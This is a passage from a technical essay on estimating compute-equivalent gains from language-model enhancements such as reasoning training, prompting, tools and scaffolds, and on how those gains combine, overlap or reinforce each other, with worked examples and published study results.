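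Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single figure but think the figures together show the typical size of a gain. That holds if the errors are as likely to be high as low. The lower-bound method lowers the figures, but undertrained large models and selected benchmarks raise them, and averaging won't remove a bias that most of the figures share. Cheap enhancements can probably be worth a severalfold increase in training compute on tasks that suit them. The claim that a typical one is worth a 20-fold increase is much less well supported.

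### What reasoning models changed

The main recent estimate concerns reasoning models, which developers train to work through a long chain of thought before answering. The training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In effect, training now produces the chain of thought that prompts used to elicit.

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, estimates how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch thought o1 was probably built from GPT-4o. It based the estimate on an S-shaped curve fitted to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute. Across several pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic models and three benchmarks, the gains ranged from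 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of 10.

The pairs are partly guesses, because the companies don't say which model each reasoning model started from. The curve also ignores other improvements in training over the same years, which could make the estimate too low. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, including one about guessing where a photo was taken. So the figure of 10 is a rough middle value for a few maths and science tests. People who repeat the figure can easily leave out the range. For example, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, gives the gain of 10 on the same three benchmarks without the range.

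The factor of 10 also combines two effects, since reasoning models have had extra training and also write much more before they answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with its extended thinking on or off, which let Epoch's researchers separate the two. They found that each contributed about equally, which would mean a factor of about 3 each. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argues that for o1 most of the gain came from longer thinking. He takes 1,000 times more computation per answer to be worth about as much as 100 times more training compute, so *k* times more thinking is worth about *k*^(2/3) times more training. Reasoning training let o1 make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer, and 30^(2/3) is roughly 10. By this rough calculation, longer thinking alone would account for the whole gain. Different models and benchmarks could explain some of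 the disagreement, but the gap between 3 and 10 gives a fair idea of how imprecise these conversions are.

A more lasting change is that the one-time compute for enhancements has grown. In the 2023 table, fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much compute as the original training, and reasoning training for the first reasoning models added about 1%. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* includes an estimate that reasoning training for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with scores close to o1's, took about 20% as much compute as its base model's main training run. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model's reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as its main training run.

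The 2023 definition leaves the compute used by the enhancement out of *C*, which did not matter when that compute was tiny. If an enhancement uses a fraction *r* of the original compute, the right comparison is between *C′* and *(1 + r)C*, so the net gain is the CEG divided by *1 + r*. A gain of 10 falls to 8.3 when *r* is 20%, and to 5 when the enhancement uses as much compute as the main run.

The gain and the cost also affect each other. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) presents the same factor of 10 as a saving. In its illustrative example, a developer could spend about $20 million on the main run instead of $200 million, plus $2 million on reasoning training, and get the same overall performance. This is the other version of the gain, compute saved at equal performance, and as the example of the two curves showed, a number from one version can't simply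 be used for the other.

The multipliers seem to be smaller for ordinary improvements. In a remark that appears in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that the training improvements leading companies regularly find have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 1.2 for the frequent small ones, 2 for medium ones and 10 for the rare large ones. Training improvements are not directly comparable with prompts and tools, but the companies' everyday multipliers are much closer to the second chain-of-thought estimate than to most of the 2023 table.

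### Measuring a gain by experiment

Most of these errors come from relying on other people's results, and a controlled experiment avoids many of them. Davidson and colleagues recommend choosing the benchmarks beforehand, then testing models of different sizes from one compute-optimally trained family, with and without the enhancement. Plotting performance against the logarithm of compute gives two curves. The horizontal distance between them at any level of performance is the gain, so the experimenter can see whether it grows, shrinks or stays constant. For scaffolds, the baseline can be the same models in a very basic scaffold, so that they can at least attempt the tasks. The result is then the gain over that basic scaffold, and it should be reported with the running cost.

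This works well for small and medium models but is harder to apply to the most capable one, which is usually the model an evaluator cares about. No plain model has more compute, so *C′* lies beyond the end of the curve and the experimenter has to extrapolate. For very large gains, *C′* may be impossible to reach because there isn't enough text to train on. The experimenter can instead measure compute saved by finding the smallest enhanced model that matches the largest plain one. This avoids extrapolation but understates what the enhancement adds to the largest model if the enhancement helps larger models more, as chain of thought often does. In the example with the two curves, measuring compute saved gives 10, while the extra-compute version gives 32.

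## Multiplying the gains, and what that assumes

An evaluator who has a compute-equivalent gain for each enhancement on the list will usually want to multiply them. If one enhancement is worth 2 times the training compute and another 3 times, the two together would then be worth 6 times. Gundlach and colleagues use these numbers to illustrate what they call the conventional theory of gains, and they cite Davidson and colleagues as holding it. That is a little unfair, because Davidson and colleagues say one might naively expect the gains to multiply, but suspect that multiplying overstates the result.

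The rule combines an identity, which always holds, with an assumption, which often doesn't.

### The identity

Take a model trained with compute *C*. With enhancement A, it scores as well as a plain model trained with a larger amount, *X*. With A and B, it scores as well as a plain model trained with *Y*. A's gain is *X/C* and the combined gain is *Y/C*. B's conditional gain, which is what B adds once A is in place, is *Y/X*. So

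*Y/C = (X/C) × (Y/X)*

The *X* cancels, so the combined gain equals A's gain times B's conditional gain, whether the two enhancements help each other, interfere with each other or don't interact. The only requirement is that some plain model, real or extrapolated, could reach each score.

Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers, is a real example. Davidson and colleagues estimate that, on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, fine-tuning alone gave a gain of 5 and fine-tuning plus majority voting gave a gain of 12. Majority voting's conditional gain was therefore 12/5, or 2.4.

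An evaluator could also start the chain from B, which would change the two factors but not their product. Each further enhancement adds a factor, so the combined gain from three is A's gain, times B's gain given A, times C's gain given A and B. But measuring the last factor requires running the model with every enhancement on, which gives the combined score directly, so the evaluator doesn't need the chain.

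The conditional gain also has to come from the curve for plain models. Researchers often use the curve for models that already have A, since that is the comparison they ran, and the answer can be quite different. In the earlier example of two curves, the plain model scored 40 at one unit of compute and gained 10 points per tenfold increase, while the model with enhancement A scored 50 and gained 15. Suppose B lifts the enhanced model's score at one unit from 50 to 65. On the enhanced model's curve, B is worth a tenfold increase in compute. A's gain at one unit is also tenfold, so the product is 100. But a plain model needs about 316 units to score 65. If B's gain comes from the enhanced curve, the product is right only when the evaluator uses A's gain at ten units, which is about 32.

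### The independence assumption

The *independence assumption* replaces B's conditional gain with B's gain on its own. The combined gain is then a product of separate gains, many of them already published. With ten enhancements, this takes ten measurements, whereas testing every combination would take 1,023.

Multiplying the gains assumes that the enhancements don't overlap. If the same enhancement were listed twice under two names, a tenfold gain would be counted as a hundredfold gain. Combining gains for tools and scaffolds from separate studies comes close to this kind of double counting.

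Published figures also mix separate gains with conditional ones, which are measured on top of another enhancement. In the 2023 table, verification has a gain above 26 over a model with no verifier, while step-by-step feedback has a gain of about 8 over a model that already has a verifier. Multiplying those two at least follows the form of the chain, though the figures come from different models and different maths tests. Multiplying verification by few-shot prompting, which also has a gain above 26, assumes that the two gains are independent. The few-shot figure also comes from a language-understanding test, so the product wouldn't describe the gain on any actual task.

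The *interaction term* measures how far a combination departs from independence:

*interaction = log₁₀ [ combined gain / (A's gain × B's gain) ]*

The error from multiplying the individual gains can be measured as the base-10 logarithm of the combined gain divided by their product. It is zero if the enhancements are independent, negative if they overlap and positive if they have synergy. A value of −1 means that the product is ten times too high, and 0.3 means that the combined gain is about twice the product. With three or more enhancements, a total near zero can result from overlap in one pair offsetting synergy in another.

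Comparing the product of the separate gains with the combined gain can mislead if the gains were not measured independently. Researchers often start from a complete system and remove one part at a time, which measures each part's gain with all the others in place. If two parts reinforce each other, removing either one does a lot of damage, and the product of the two gains is larger than the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured four changes to small transformers this way. The product was 3.55 and the measured combined gain was 1.33 (or 2.7, using individual training runs instead of fitted curves). This result points towards synergy, although they call it sub-multiplicative, which sounds like overlap. If the parts only overlapped, gains measured by removal would multiply to less than the combined gain. Their own explanation fits this reading, since they compare the result to putting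 a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might do far worse than in the Model T.

### Between the largest gain and the product

Suppose there is no synergy, so that no enhancement is worth more in a combination than it is alone. Each conditional gain in the chain is then at most the separate gain, and the combined gain cannot exceed the product. The best combination cannot be worth less than the largest single gain either, because the user can always switch everything else off. So

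*largest single gain ≤ gain of the best combination ≤ product of all the gains*

The lower end applies to the best combination, which may leave out some enhancements. Using every enhancement at once can be worse than using just one, because an elaborate scaffold sometimes lowers scores.

The range runs from the largest single gain to the product of all the gains, so the ratio between its two ends is the product of all the gains except the largest. Three enhancements worth 1.2 each give a range from 1.2 to about 1.7, and it hardly matters where in that range the true value lies. Gains of 5, 10 and 20 give a range from 20 to 1,000.

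Lifland and colleagues use a discount to choose a point inside the range. They sort the gains from largest to smallest and count the largest in full. They raise the second to the power *M*, the third to the power *M*², and so on, then multiply the results. With *M* = 0 only the largest gain counts, and with *M* = 1 the result is the full product. They chose *M* = 0.6, partly by trying a few combinations and keeping the value that seemed roughly right.

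Their estimates for an average task were 169 for better fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. Multiplying these in full gives about 860 million, while the formula with *M* at 0.6 gives about 45,000. They consider any *M* from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible, which gives a range from about 1,200 to 2.4 million.

With synergy, the combined gain can exceed the product of the separate gains, so the product is no longer the upper end of the range. Verification, for example, needs both the attempts and the verifier. A hundred attempts with no way to choose among them give no gain, since an attempt picked at random is no better than a single try. A verifier with only one answer to rate gives no gain either. Each part alone has a gain of 1, so the product is 1, but together their gain is above 26.

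Davidson and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the two parts as one enhancement. An evaluator can do the same with any parts that obviously depend on each other, such as a debugger and a scaffold that lets the model use it repeatedly. Grouping doesn't help with a synergy that nobody has noticed. The product is an upper bound only if there is no synergy anywhere on the list, and that assumption is least plausible for tools and scaffolds.

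Even without synergy, the range describes what the listed enhancements could do together, which some actors could not afford. Running costs also multiply, and more reliably than gains do. By the figures in the 2023 table, using chain of thought and verification together could cost 2,000 times as much per question. Some enhancements are also substitutes, as Lifland and colleagues point out, so a user has to pick one.

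### Why lower bounds don't multiply into a bound

Many published gains are lower bounds, but their product is not necessarily a lower bound on the combined gain. Suppose the published gains for two enhancements are "above 5" and "above 10", and the true gains are 8 and 20. Without synergy, the true combined gain is somewhere between 20 and 160. The product of the published figures, 50, could be too high because the enhancements overlap, or too low because the true gains are larger than the published figures.

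The evaluator can safely use only the largest of the separate lower bounds as a lower bound on the combined gain. If one enhancement is worth more than a factor of 10, the best combination is too. An upper bound on the combined gain would require upper bounds on the separate gains, but finding a small enhanced model that beats a larger plain one gives only a lower bound.

Multiplication also compounds any bias the figures share. If researchers chose favourable benchmarks and this doubled each of five reported gains, the product would be 32 times too high.

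### A worked example

Suppose a model scores 30% on a set of tasks, and models without enhancements gain 10 points with each tenfold increase in training compute. Enhancement A alone raises the score to 37%, B alone to 40% and C alone to 43%. A is therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(7/10), or about 5, B by 10 and C by about 20. The product of these gains is 1,000, or three tenfold increases, so the predicted score is 60%.

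The slope of the curve doesn't affect this prediction. If plain models gained only 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, the gains would be about 25, 100 and 400, and their product would be a million, but the predicted score would still be 60%. On a straight curve, multiplying the gains gives the same score as adding the points (30 + 7 + 10 + 13). Converting to compute changes the predicted score only when the curve bends or when the gains come from different tests.

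Adding points eventually gives an impossible prediction, though. Three more enhancements of the same sizes would raise the prediction to 90%, and another three would raise it to 120%.

Independence can also mean that each enhancement removes a fixed share of the failures. The plain model fails 70 of every 100 tasks. A fixes 7 of these, or 10%, while B fixes about 14% and C about 19%. If each still fixes that share of the failures the others leave, the number remaining is 70 × 0.90 × 0.86 × 0.81, or about 44, and the predicted score is 56%. This rule never predicts more than 100%. With six enhancements it gives 72%, while adding points gives 90%.

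| Rule for combining A, B and C | Combined gain | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the largest gain counts | 20 | 43% |
| Discounted product with *M* = 0.6 | About 140 | 52% |
| Each removes a fixed share of failures | About 400 | 56% |
| Full product | 1,000 | 60% |

The last two rules are both reasonable definitions of independence, but they disagree about what counts as overlap. A combined score of 58% for the three enhancements would count as overlap on the compute scale, because it is below 60%, and as synergy on the failure scale, because it is above 56%.

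Pharmacologists have the same problem with drug combinations. *What is synergy?* (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015) discusses their two main definitions of "no interaction". The Bliss model assumes each drug acts on a fixed share of whatever the other leaves, like the failure rule here. The Loewe model uses equivalent doses, which is closer to converting an enhancement into training compute. The same combination can be synergistic under one model and antagonistic under the other. At a 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, researchers agreed only that anyone who claims synergy should say which model they used. Tang and colleagues add that people have tended to favour whichever model predicts a weaker combined effect, because that makes synergy easier to find.

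The Loewe model is built so that a drug combined with itself shows neither synergy nor antagonism, since the combination is just a larger dose. Both rules for enhancements fail this test. In the worked example, counting A twice predicts 44% when adding points and 43% when using shares of failures, but the right answer is still 37%.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on an additive scale, a multiplicative scale or both. Two enhancements that both work therefore can't be independent on both scales, so an evaluator who reports independence has to name the scale.

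For a safety decision, the model's combined score matters more than whether its enhancements count as synergistic or overlapping. Tang and colleagues make a similar distinction between synergy and efficacy, since a strongly synergistic pair of drugs may still be too weak to work as a treatment. Likewise, a model can cross a danger threshold with three overlapping enhancements and stay well below it with two strongly synergistic ones.

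### InstructGPT and the figure of 3,900

The largest gain in Davidson and colleagues' summary table comes from multiplication. It is for InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 in two steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning to push the model towards answers that people would prefer, as predicted by a second model trained on human rankings. They did this with models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The main measure was how often human judges preferred a model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter model that had been through only the first step.

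Davidson and colleagues took their figures from a chart of these results. They concluded that the first step improved on GPT-3 with a good prompt more than making the model 30 times larger would, and that the second improved on the first more than making it 130 times larger would. Using size as a stand-in for compute, as with PaLM, gives 30 × 130 = 3,900. A footnote to the same calculation has 4 × 130 = 520. The 4 seems to be the increase from 1.3 to 6 billion parameters, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

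This calculation doesn't need the independence assumption. Ouyang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only to models that had already been through the first step, so 130 is a conditional gain, which is what the chain requires. But the two gains come from different curves. The gain of 130 comes from a 1.3-billion-parameter model with both steps doing better than a 175-billion-parameter model with only the first. Completing the chain requires knowing how large a prompted GPT-3 would need to be to match that 175-billion model. The gain of 30 was measured for a model with the first step and only 6 billion parameters, so using it here assumes that the gain is at least as large at 175 billion. That implies a GPT-3 with more than 5 trillion parameters, and no such model existed to check against.

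Plain GPT-3 may not catch up at any size. Ouyang and colleagues say that making models bigger doesn't inherently make them better at following a user's intent, so the curve for plain models may be nearly flat. Davidson and colleagues themselves call the result overly optimistic, because human preference is exactly what the reinforcement learning was optimising. Their reading of the chart also gives the prompt alone a gain of more than 130 times, so multiplying by it as well would bring the total above 500,000.

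A direct comparison gives a lower estimate. Judges preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had solved examples in its prompt. This puts the combined gain of the two steps above 130 without multiplying separate gains or relying on a hypothetical model, but only for following instructions. Davidson and colleagues found gains above 130 on three language benchmarks and little or no gain on the others. Reinforcement learning made the model worse on some tests, including reading comprehension and translation, and the OpenAI team had to change the training to recover most of the loss. Lifland and colleagues put the gain from InstructGPT's training at about 30 for an average task.

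### The case for multiplying anyway

Davidson and colleagues doubt that gains can simply be multiplied, because five rows of their table (Toolformer, few-shot prompting, chain of thought, verification and step-by-step feedback) would give an absurdly high total of nearly a million. They suspect that returns diminish as more enhancements are applied to the same task. The highest gains they found did come from combinations, but they didn't trust those individual figures enough to draw a conclusion, and few studies reported enhancements both separately and together. Lifland and colleagues add that some tasks probably have a ceiling. They think it would be practically impossible to find enhancements that make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would cap the total gain on that task below 10,000.

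The method is still useful because it takes little time or money and can be used before anyone has built the stack. It also shows where the uncertainty is. When every gain except one is small, the range is narrow and a rough answer may be enough. When several are large, the estimate depends almost entirely on how they interact, so the evaluator can test those few together before the rest.

The range is easier to use as a score than as a multiple of compute. In the worked example, a later test can check whether the score falls between 43% and 60%, unless there is synergy, while the range of 20 to 1,000 times the compute depends on the slope of the curve.

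It also helps a team judge a stack they have built. If the complete stack for A, B and C scores 41%, it is doing worse than C alone, and something in it is probably lowering the score. If it scores 70%, then either some of the parts strengthen each other or one of the separate measurements was too low. Both are worth investigating, because the same fault may affect every other estimate that uses those numbers.

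## Measuring overlap and synergy between enhancements

Without synergy, the three enhancements in the worked example are together equivalent to between 20 and 1,000 times the training compute. A few more runs through the whole task set, each with a different combination of enhancements switched on, can narrow that range a lot. Suppose A and B together score 45%, A and C 47%, B and C 47%, and all three 48%. All three together then score 18 points above the plain model, which is equivalent to 10^(18/10), or about 63 times the training compute, so the 1,000 obtained by multiplying the separate gains was about sixteen times too high.

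An evaluator who can run the full stack can use the 48% result without correction. The other runs help when the full stack is hard to assemble, for instance because different groups wrote the code for its parts, or when the evaluator has to decide which parts to leave out.

### Choosing which combinations to run

| Design | Runs for *k* enhancements | For 3 | For 5 | For 10 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
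| Each one alone | *k* + 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 | All interactions |
| Adding one at a time | *k* + 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 | What each would add in a different order |
| Removing one at a time | *k* + 2 | 5 | 7 | 12 | The value of parts that cover for each other |
| All pairs | 1 + *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 | 7 | 16 | 56 | Interactions among three or more |
| Every combination | 2^*k* | 8 | 32 | 1,024 | Nothing, apart from noise |

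The counts include a run of the plain model.

Developers usually build a stack by adding one part at a time. In the order A, B, C, the score goes from 30% to 37%, 45% and 48%, and C seems to be worth 3 points, or a factor of 2. In the order C, B, A, the score goes from 30% to 43%, 47% and 48%, and C seems to be worth 13 points, or a factor of 20. Both are correct measures of C's gain, given the parts already in the stack. Ten enhancements can be added in more than three million orders, and a published table normally shows one.

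A more careful developer uses greedy search, trying every remaining part at each step and keeping the best. This can take as many runs as testing all pairs, and it can still stop too early. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran all 32 combinations of five scaffold parts: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On HotpotQA, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.284 out of 1 with tools alone. Adding structured reasoning lowered the score to 0.217 and adding reflection lowered it to 0.212, but adding both gave 0.271. A greedy search would stop at tools and never try adding both. In this case that would do no harm, because tools alone scored highest.

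Liu also argues that greedy search fails on the school maths problems of GSM8K because it stops at tools alone, which score 0.22, while the best stack scores 0.43. The published scores contradict this. Adding reflection to tools raised the score to 0.33, and adding structured reasoning raised that to 0.43, so greedy search would have found the best stack in two more steps.

Removing one part at a time from the full stack has the opposite problem. In the worked example, removing A lowers the score by 1 point, removing B by 1 and removing C by 3. These losses add up to only 5 points, although the full stack adds 18, because the remaining parts make up for most of what each removed part did. If a developer removed both A and B as nearly useless, the score would fall to 43%.

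When parts reinforce each other, removing them one at a time overstates what each contributes. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) reports the effect of switching off two feedback channels in an agent's memory, one for facts and one for skills. Switching off the fact channel alone lowered performance by 6.00 points and the skill channel alone by 2.83, but switching off both lowered it by only 3.50.

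Running every combination allows a fairer division of credit. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages what a part adds over every possible order of adding the parts. In the worked example it gives A about 4.2 points, B 5.7 and C 8.2, which add up to 18 before rounding. These values help in deciding which part deserves more engineering, but they don't predict the score of any particular stack.

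### The pairwise correction

The interaction between two enhancements, in points, is

*interaction of A and B = score of AB − score of A − score of B + score of the plain model*

The interaction between A and B is the score with both, minus the scores with each alone, plus the plain score, which is 45 − 37 − 40 + 30, or −2 points. It is −3 points for A and C, and −6 for B and C. Adding the three separate gains to the plain score predicted 60%. Including these interactions lowers the prediction by 11 points to 49%, a gain of 19 points over the plain score. The measured score is 48%, and the remaining one-point difference is an interaction among all three enhancements.

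The example's curve is straight, with every 10 points equal to a factor of 10, so the same correction works on the gains. The interactions multiply the product of the gains by about 0.63, 0.50 and 0.25, reducing it from 1,000 to 79. If the curve bends, the evaluator should convert each measured score to a gain before calculating interactions.

The pair scores also narrow the range, provided that no enhancement ever adds more to a larger stack than to a smaller one. B adds 4 points to C alone, so it would add at most 4 to A and C together. A and C score 47%, so the full stack would score at most 51%. The best combination scores at least as high as the best pair, so the range shrinks from 43–60%, based on the separate scores, to 47–51%.

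The assumption is strong. Liu compared how much the same part added to a smaller stack and to a larger stack that contained the smaller one. The part added more to the larger stack in 183 of 325 comparisons. Noise probably explains many of these, since chance alone would produce this result about half the time.

The correction gets worse quickly as the list grows. For *k* enhancements it works out as

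*prediction = sum of the pair scores − (k − 2) × sum of the single scores + (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 × plain score*

With five enhancements, the formula multiplies any error in the score for one enhancement alone by 3 and any error in the score without enhancements by 6. If all the scores have independent errors of the same typical size, the prediction's typical error is about 2.6 times that size for three enhancements, 9.5 times for five and 45 times for ten.

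Both estimates can be checked against Liu's published scores. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the separate scores predict 0.33 for all five parts together, the pairwise formula predicts an impossible −0.22, and the measured score was 0.21. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the separate scores predict 0.33, the pairwise formula predicts 0.50, and the measured score was 0.37. The pairwise correction is best kept for three or four large enhancements with carefully measured scores.

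### Noise, repeats and half-size designs

Even a single interaction is hard to measure, because it combines the errors of four scores. On 60 tasks with one attempt each, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, which makes the standard error of an interaction about 13. None of the interactions in the worked example would be detectable. Detecting the largest, −6, at two standard errors would take more than a thousand attempts per combination. Using the same tasks in every run helps, because a hard task then lowers all four scores and its effect partly cancels.

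Repeating whole runs shows how much of a difference is due to chance. In Liu's first run on HotpotQA, adding structured reasoning to tools seemed to lower the score by 0.067. Over ten repeats the drop was 0.018, well within the noise. Tools alone still scored higher than all five parts together (0.233 against 0.177).

When running every combination would take too much compute, a balanced half may be enough. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, studied five changes to how a small language model is built and trained, and ran 16 of the 32 combinations: the five single changes, the ten sets of three, and all five together. Each change is on in half of these runs, and each pair appears together equally often, so comparisons of averages are fair.

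A half-size design cannot separate the interaction of two changes from the interaction of the other three, a problem statisticians call aliasing. In Liu's data, the combination of tools, structured reasoning and reflection scored about 0.175 higher than expected from their scores alone and in pairs. A half-size design could have made this look like an interaction between planning and memory.

Sengupta ran each combination twice. A statistical estimate from the first set of runs put the noise about six times higher than the repeats did, and relying on it would have meant dismissing several real effects. The large gains mostly combined, with small interactions that appeared again in the second set. A gate on the model's attention layers helped on its own but gave almost no benefit on average across the combinations. These are all changes to training, so the results are limited evidence of how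 prompts and scaffolds combine, but the same design works for both kinds of enhancement.

### Minerva, AlphaCode and WebGPT

Most of the 2023 evidence on combinations comes from papers that used only part of such a design. Davidson and colleagues estimated the following gains for Minerva.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and majority voting | What voting added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | About 700 times |
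| OCWCourses (university science problems) | 67 | 2,400 | About 36 times |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 5 | 6 | 1.2 times |
| MMLU, science and maths part | 5 | 12 | 2.4 times |

The last column shows the gain from voting on top of fine-tuning. Without a score for PaLM with voting alone, we can't tell whether the two enhancements overlap or reinforce each other on any of these benchmarks. The contrast between 700 and 1.2 is also much less informative than it looks, because both figures on MATH come from extending a straight line far beyond the largest PaLM model and are unreliable. The firmest finding for MATH is that an 8-billion-parameter Minerva scored higher than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, so fine-tuning alone was worth more than a 67-fold increase in parameters. The number of answers used for voting also differed, with at least 64 per question on the harder benchmarks and 16 on the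 others.

DeepMind tested AlphaCode, its system for programming contests, by adding six techniques one at a time to a model with 1 billion parameters. After each addition, it measured the share of problems solved with 1,000 candidate programs per problem.

| Technique added | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | |
| An extra training objective (predicting masked words) | 6.6% | −0.1 |
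| Tempering (sharpening the model's predictions in training) | 7.7% | +1.1 |
| Tags and difficulty ratings for each problem | 6.8% | −0.9 |
| Labelling training solutions as right or wrong | 10.6% | +3.8 |
| Extra training that favours the most promising solutions | 12.4% | +1.8 |
| Submitting one program from each of the largest groups that behave alike | 12.2% | −0.2 |

Three of the six steps lowered the score, though some of the drops were small enough that chance could explain them. Because the techniques were added in only one order, we can't tell whether removing tags and ratings after the 0.9-point drop would have improved the final system or taken away something the next step needed. The combined gain is easier to establish. A 300-million-parameter model with all six techniques solved 7.5%, more than the 1-billion-parameter model with none. The larger model took about 6 times as much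 compute to train, so the six techniques together helped at least as much as that extra compute.

The published gains for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to use a web browser, give no evidence of synergy or overlap between the fine-tuning and best-of-n. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 13 from the fine-tuning and more than 220 from the fine-tuning and best-of-n together. If both figures came from the same test, best-of-n would have multiplied the gain by about 17. But the 13 comes from ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, and the 220 comes from TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The 13 also measures the effect of having eight times as much fine-tuning data, rather than the effect of adding the browser. The 220 is the ratio of compute between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models in the comparison. Measuring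 synergy or overlap would require TruthfulQA results for the browser alone and for best-of-n alone.

### Newer models, tested alone and together

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 include the four scores needed to measure an interaction. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on translating 400 graduate-level theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. It covered all eight combinations of three tools: feedback from the Lean compiler, a search for existing definitions, and drafts from a smaller specialist model. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on 480 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, with low or medium reasoning effort and with or without Python. *Can Small Agents Collaborate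 to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with and without step-by-step thinking, and with and without tools.

| Study and tasks | Enhancements X and Y | Neither | X | Y | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, Lean | Compiler feedback; search | 19.75% | 61.25% | 33.00% | 62.00% | −12.5 |
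| Beger and colleagues, puzzles as text | More reasoning; Python | 68.3% | 77.1% | 67.9% | 75.6% | −1.1 |
| Beger and colleagues, puzzles as images | More reasoning; Python | 6.7% | 5.6% | 18.1% | 29.2% | +12.2 |
| Żywot and colleagues, competition maths | Thinking; tools used directly | 18.3% | 36.7% | 20.0% | 40.0% | +1.6 |
| Żywot and colleagues, competition maths | Thinking; tools run by helper agents | 18.3% | 36.7% | 20.0% | 55.0% | +16.6 |

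In the Lean experiment, search alone added 13 points and the specialist's drafts alone added 5. Once the model had compiler feedback, search added less than 1 point and the drafts lowered the score by 2.5. Adding the three separate gains predicts 79% for the full stack, and the pairwise correction predicts about 58%. The measured score was 60.5%, slightly below the 62% from compiler feedback and search without the drafts. The correction worked well in this experiment, which had three enhancements, one of them dominant, and measured each score on 400 theorems.

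The clearest synergy is on the image puzzles. More reasoning did not change the score by itself, but it added 11 points once the model had Python. That counts as synergy on any scale that rises with the score, including compute, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which definition of independence is used. The interaction is about four standard errors from zero, by a rough calculation that treats the runs as independent.

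The result for Qwen3-8B is weaker evidence because the scores appear to come from a set of 60 problems, which would make the 16.6-point interaction a difference of ten correct answers. But with helper agents, the interaction was positive on all five of the study's benchmarks, including 11 points on GPQA's science questions. When the model used its tools directly, the gains from tools and thinking were roughly additive. An evaluator who recorded both set-ups as "tools" would get very different results for how tools combine with thinking.

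### Why enhancements overlap or reinforce each other

Two enhancements usually overlap because they fix the same failures. Suppose a model fails 20 of 100 tasks because it gets names wrong. If one tool fixes 15 of these and another fixes 12, the two together can fix at most 20, not 27. In the Lean experiment, both tools drew on the same installed library, and a compiler error about an unknown name gives the model much the same information as searching for that name. Search still cut the number of compiler calls by about 30%, a saving that can be missed when only scores are compared.

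A score near its maximum, like GPT-4 Turbo's 1.00 on the buffer overflow tasks, leaves little room for further gains, so enhancements appear to overlap even when they fix unrelated problems. *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) reports a milder case, in which one copy of an instruction raised a measure of compliance to 73.4% and a second copy added only 1.4 points. Testing on harder tasks would show whether the second enhancement has any effect.

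Enhancements can also use up the same limited token budget. Tool descriptions take part of it before the model starts work, and planning takes more. Liu allowed four steps of at most 256 tokens each, which may be why planning lowered the average score, though the experiments did not establish the cause.

Synergy tends to arise when a task has several steps and one of them blocks the rest. Suppose a task needs two steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, so it succeeds 9% of the time. Raising either step to 90% brings the success rate to 27%. Raising both brings it to 81%, 36 points more than the sum of the separate gains would predict. The puzzles given as images fit this pattern. Longer reasoning didn't help because the model often misread the size of the grid. With Python, it could analyse the image and use the extra effort to run more code.

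A blocking step also explains a result from *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). *WHALE* combined fine-tuning with an automatic search for a better scaffold, using Qwen3.5-2B on competition maths. The model ran out of tokens before finishing 96% of its answers. Scaffold search alone scored 0.42%, because no scaffold could stop the model from rambling. Fine-tuning alone taught it to write shorter answers and scored 15.42%.

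When Kim and colleagues did all the fine-tuning and then all the searching, the model scored 15.63%, so the search seemed to add almost nothing. When they alternated short rounds of each, it scored 24.79%. After one round of fine-tuning, a search with a tenth as many attempts improved the format of the model's answers several times more than the full search had on the original model. The 24.79% is probably somewhat high, because they chose the best point in the alternating run by its score on the test problems.

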